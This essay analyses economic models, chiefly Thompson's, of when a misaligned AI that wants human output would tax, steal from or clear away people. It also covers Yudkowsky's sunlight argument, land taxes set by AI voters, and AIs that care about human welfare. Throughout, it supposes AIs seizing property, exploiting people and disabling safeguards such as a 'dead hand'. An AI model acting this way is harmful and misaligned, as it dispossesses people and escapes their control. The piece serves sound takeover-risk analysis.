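Thompson starts from gloomier assumptions. The AI in his models gives no weight to human welfare and wants something that people produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. He then removes people's defences one at a time.

At first, a government can still punish the AI for stealing, but the threat works only if punishment would harm people less than tolerating the theft. If stealing zinc does people 50 units of harm and punishing the theft does them 20, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. But if punishment means shutting down computers that hospitals rely on, which does 80 units of harm, the AI expects people to tolerate the theft, so it steals. Dependence on AI can therefore weaken the law before any AI is strong enough to defy it.

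In the next case, no government can punish the AI, but it has rivals of similar strength. If it takes too much, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what they make. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It breaks down if the AIs collude.

In the third situation, people cannot leave, and a patient AI limits its taxes so that they keep producing. It might commit to a fixed tax rate so that they invest more. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and expects a patient AI to feed, educate and provide medical care to the people it exploited, as far as this raised their output. People could therefore avoid destruction but still have very bad lives.

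Finally, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect what people would produce later. Here Thompson borrows from a study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and an AI that wants more zinc has to pay people before they produce it. Suppose the AI would get 80 from the zinc one period later, or 60 now from ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if it values a gain next period at least 75% as much as the same gain now.

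### When does taxing beat seizing?

The rival AI and the monopolist follow the same rule. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it could get every year from a moderate tax. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value the AI places on next year relative to this year. The total value of each policy is:

Taxing: T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)

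Seizing: S + ds + d²s + … = S + ds / (1 − d)

Taxing is at least as good when:

T / (1 − d) ≥ S + ds / (1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, or:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by seizing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the drop in its income from the year of the seizure to the next, discounted by d. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, then 90d must be at least 70, so d must be at least about 0.78. With these numbers, an AI that values next year's income at 90% of this year's will tax people instead of seizing their property.

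Thompson assumes that S > T > s. His argument depends mostly on T being greater than s. In his model, income falls after a seizure because people have lost their reason or means to produce, and the AI has no better use for what they leave behind. He uses comparative advantage to justify the AI's interest in human output.

If clearing people away frees land and energy worth 40 a year to the AI, then s is 40 instead of 10. In that case 60d would have to be at least 70, which is impossible because d cannot exceed 1. The table shows the total value of each policy.

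| Value of next year relative to this year (d) | Tax of 30 a year | Seize, then 10 a year | Seize, then 40 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 123 | 193 |
| 0.78 | 136 | 135 | 242 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 190 | 460 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 1,090 | 4,060 |

This test is an inference from Thompson's model that his paper does not draw. With an s of 40, seizing brings in more than taxing in the first year and every later year, so even a patient AI would gain more by seizing. People are therefore protected only if what is left of their output after they have eaten is worth more to the AI than the best other use of their land and energy. The farmer failed this test because an acre worth 20 sacks left at most 4 to hand over.

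Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. If people's land is worth more than their output, the AI's patience no longer protects them, and being able to leave may not either. An AI that wants the land benefits when its inhabitants leave, and a rival has no selfish reason to take in people who would cost it more than they produced. Payment in advance also fails, because a subsistence farm contains little zinc but still takes up an acre of land.

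The cost of clearing people away could protect them for a while. Suppose clearing costs the AI 150 in the first year, so that it starts with a loss of 50 and then earns 40 a year. At a d of 0.80, taxing is worth more than clearing (150 against 110), but at 0.95 it is worth less (600 against 710). Thompson warns that making AI systems short-sighted, as some safety researchers have proposed, could encourage them to steal. When clearing is expensive, however, short-sightedness protects people, because only a patient AI gains more by clearing them away than by taxing them.

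People could also try to make their resources worthless to a conqueror. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy valuable resources after an AI takeover. If it destroyed three-quarters of everything, S would fall from 100 to 25 and s from 40 to 10, and a tax of 30 would be better than either. But a superintelligence might disable the system before attacking, and the system could accidentally destroy what people live on. The kill switches that Trammell and Ho describe have similar problems.

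### A billionth of the sunlight

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that a rich AI would not spare people just because supporting them would take almost none of its wealth. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to keep Earth warm, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect it to. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who was then worth about $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of Arnault's wealth, but he does not give it to everyone who asks.

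The comparison to Arnault not giving strangers $77 is about gifts, but the dispute is about property. Arnault does not take $77 from strangers, because other people would punish him. Workers also get much more than $77 from billionaires by selling them things. Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, yet stronger countries have not annexed it. These cases suggest that the weak can keep what they own when the strong restrain one another.

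If people owned only Earth's sunlight in an economy that used the whole Sun, h would be one in 2.2 billion. Independent AIs would then leave Earth alone if seizing it raised their own risk of ruin by even that much. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore most convincing for a single superintelligence, or a group that acts as one. But the share would be much larger before AIs had built much in space, because most of the energy and materials within their reach would be on Earth. Taking them from people would then bring a much larger gain.

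Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that human property law would bind a superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, quotes him comparing reliance on such law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz is criticising Trammell and Patel's prediction that the most patient human investors will end up with nearly everything. He thinks the prediction depends on unstated assumptions, including that people remain the main owners of capital, that they can still make sensible decisions when AIs are far cleverer, and that others respect their claims even to whole galaxies.

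Mowshowitz also sees a dilemma over whether AIs should own property. They would find it hard to do business if they couldn't, and the property system might stop working. But if AIs could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all the capital, even without theft. If people did not lose their wealth fast enough, he expects AIs to take it while still respecting each other's property. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power, which fits the result that a larger share is more tempting to take.

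Portugal's Inquisition is one example. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how it pursued wealthy merchants of Jewish descent, took everything they had and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they could not collect debts from someone in the Inquisition's prisons. The wider economy suffered, as the argument about precedent would predict, but the damage did not stop the Inquisition. By the same account, even the king and the nobility could do little to restrain the church.

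### Taxing people off their land

AIs could also ruin people without breaking any law. Suppose they have the votes to set a land tax of 18 sacks of grain a year on an acre that an AI firm would rent for 20. A farmer who owns and works the acre harvests only 10 sacks, so cannot pay the tax. Renting it out leaves the farmer 2 sacks after tax, but the farmer needs 6 to live. Selling does not help, because a buyer will pay only for the 2 sacks a year that the land now earns. The farmer's title is secure only while the tax is paid, and a court will take the acre if it is not.

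A land tax was one of the better ways to support people while governments answered to them, because the revenue could feed those who had no land. The danger here is that whoever spends the revenue may not answer to people. If the 18 sacks pay for projects that AIs want, AI landowners benefit from the tax they pay, while the farmer gets nothing. AIs could also tax matter instead of land, including the carbon in human bodies.

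Defenders of property rights reply that people need not keep their wealth in land. Someone who owned shares in the whole economy could pay a rising land tax out of rising dividends, provided that AI voters did not tax the dividends too. Defenders also repeat that a group that uses taxes to ruin its neighbours sets a precedent that others could use against it, and they add that AIs with different goals might disagree about whom to tax.

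That reply is weaker against a tax than against open theft. A tax of 18 sacks on every acre singles nobody out. AIs that earn 20 sacks from an acre can pay it, so they don't need to fear that it will ruin them too. The tax would fall hardest on whoever got the least out of the land, and under full automation that would usually be people.

AIs would also lack young voters' reasons for sparing pensioners, since an AI has no elderly parents and will never become an elderly human. The remaining obstacle is the difficulty of organising a majority, which superintelligent AIs might soon overcome.

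Denying AIs the vote would prevent this as long as governments could enforce the rule. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often hold secure property without full political rights, because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of trading with them. If AIs ran society, people could be in the foreigners' position, and their property would be secure only as long as AIs gained from dealing with them.

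### What AI that cared about people would add

An AI that wanted people to live well would have a reason to spare them even if they produced nothing. In Thompson's rule, this can be represented by adding a value v to each year in which people survive and keep enough to live on:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T − v

Suppose an AI would gain 100 in the period when it seized people's property (S) and 40 in each later period (s), but only 30 per period from trading with them (T). No amount of patience would then be enough to protect people. If the AI also cared about people, and valued their welfare at 20 per period (v), a discount factor (d) of 0.84 would be enough. If people produced nothing the AI wanted, so that T was zero, a v of 50 would have the same effect. Unlike a property right, this concern could also cover the tenant, who has no property for a law to protect.

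But the AI would have to care about the right things. One that valued human survival but not human freedom might keep people alive in conditions they would hate. Even in the example, v has to be large enough to outweigh the value of the resources people use, and that value could rise as the AI finds better uses for them.

A reader commenting on *Prefer Law to Values* asks why engineers who could make robots value obedience to the law would not give them other values too. In case D, this is a serious problem for the claim that law can replace values. Nobody can force the AI to obey, so it will do so only if obedience serves its interests or respect for law is one of its goals.

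Law could still matter even if AIs cared about people, because obedience to a rule is easier to check than good intentions. Anybody can see whether an AI has taken a farmer's field, but few could judge whether a plan to move the farmer was for the farmer's good. People also disagree about what they want. An AI devoted to its owner might help that owner take everyone else's land. Even an AI devoted to humanity would need a way to decide who gets a house by the sea. Courts and elections let people object when an AI gets such decisions wrong.

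Several AIs that all cared about people might also need rules among themselves. Those that spent the most on human welfare could fall behind the rest, as can happen among rival countries. A tax on all of them would remove this disadvantage, but only if the AIs that wanted it were strong enough to make the others pay.
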